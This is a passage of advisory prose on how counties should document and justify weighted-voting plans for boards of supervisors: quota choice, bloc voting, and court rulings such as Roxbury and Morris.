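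The designer should also fix the rule for choosing among alternatives before the search begins, and keep a record of that rule and of every alternative tested. Otherwise opponents can suggest that the board picked the plan that suited its members, especially if an attorney narrowed the choice to about six plans, as in Nassau in 1972.

A county should explain its choice of quota separately. In an example from LaVigne and colleagues, the quota is 163 of 326 votes, exactly half, so two opposing camps with 163 votes each could both win. A quota of 164 would prevent this without changing anyone's share of the power. If a county sets the quota above a simple majority to restrain one large town, it should say so and show what the town loses.

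When some members are likely to vote together, voting power should be calculated separately for that case. The Warren County Board of Supervisors' *2022 Weighted Vote* (2022) lists five supervisors for the town of Queensbury with 89 votes each, out of a total of 1,002. If the five vote the same way, they need only 57 more votes for a majority. The county should also calculate the other towns' power in that case.

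The judges in *Roxbury* accepted preserving town boundaries and keeping the board small and efficient as reasons for a small deviation, but in *Morris* similar reasons could not justify a deviation of 78%. The file should therefore explain why the county wants to keep its town boundaries. It should also compare the plan with equal districts, because the existence of fairer alternatives counted against the city in *Morris*.

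The weights must also be current. The clerk of Schoharie County's board said that nobody had recalculated its votes for over 30 years (Crisafulli, 2024, *County Weighted Votes To Be Adjusted*). A county in that position would have to defend weights based on outdated population figures.
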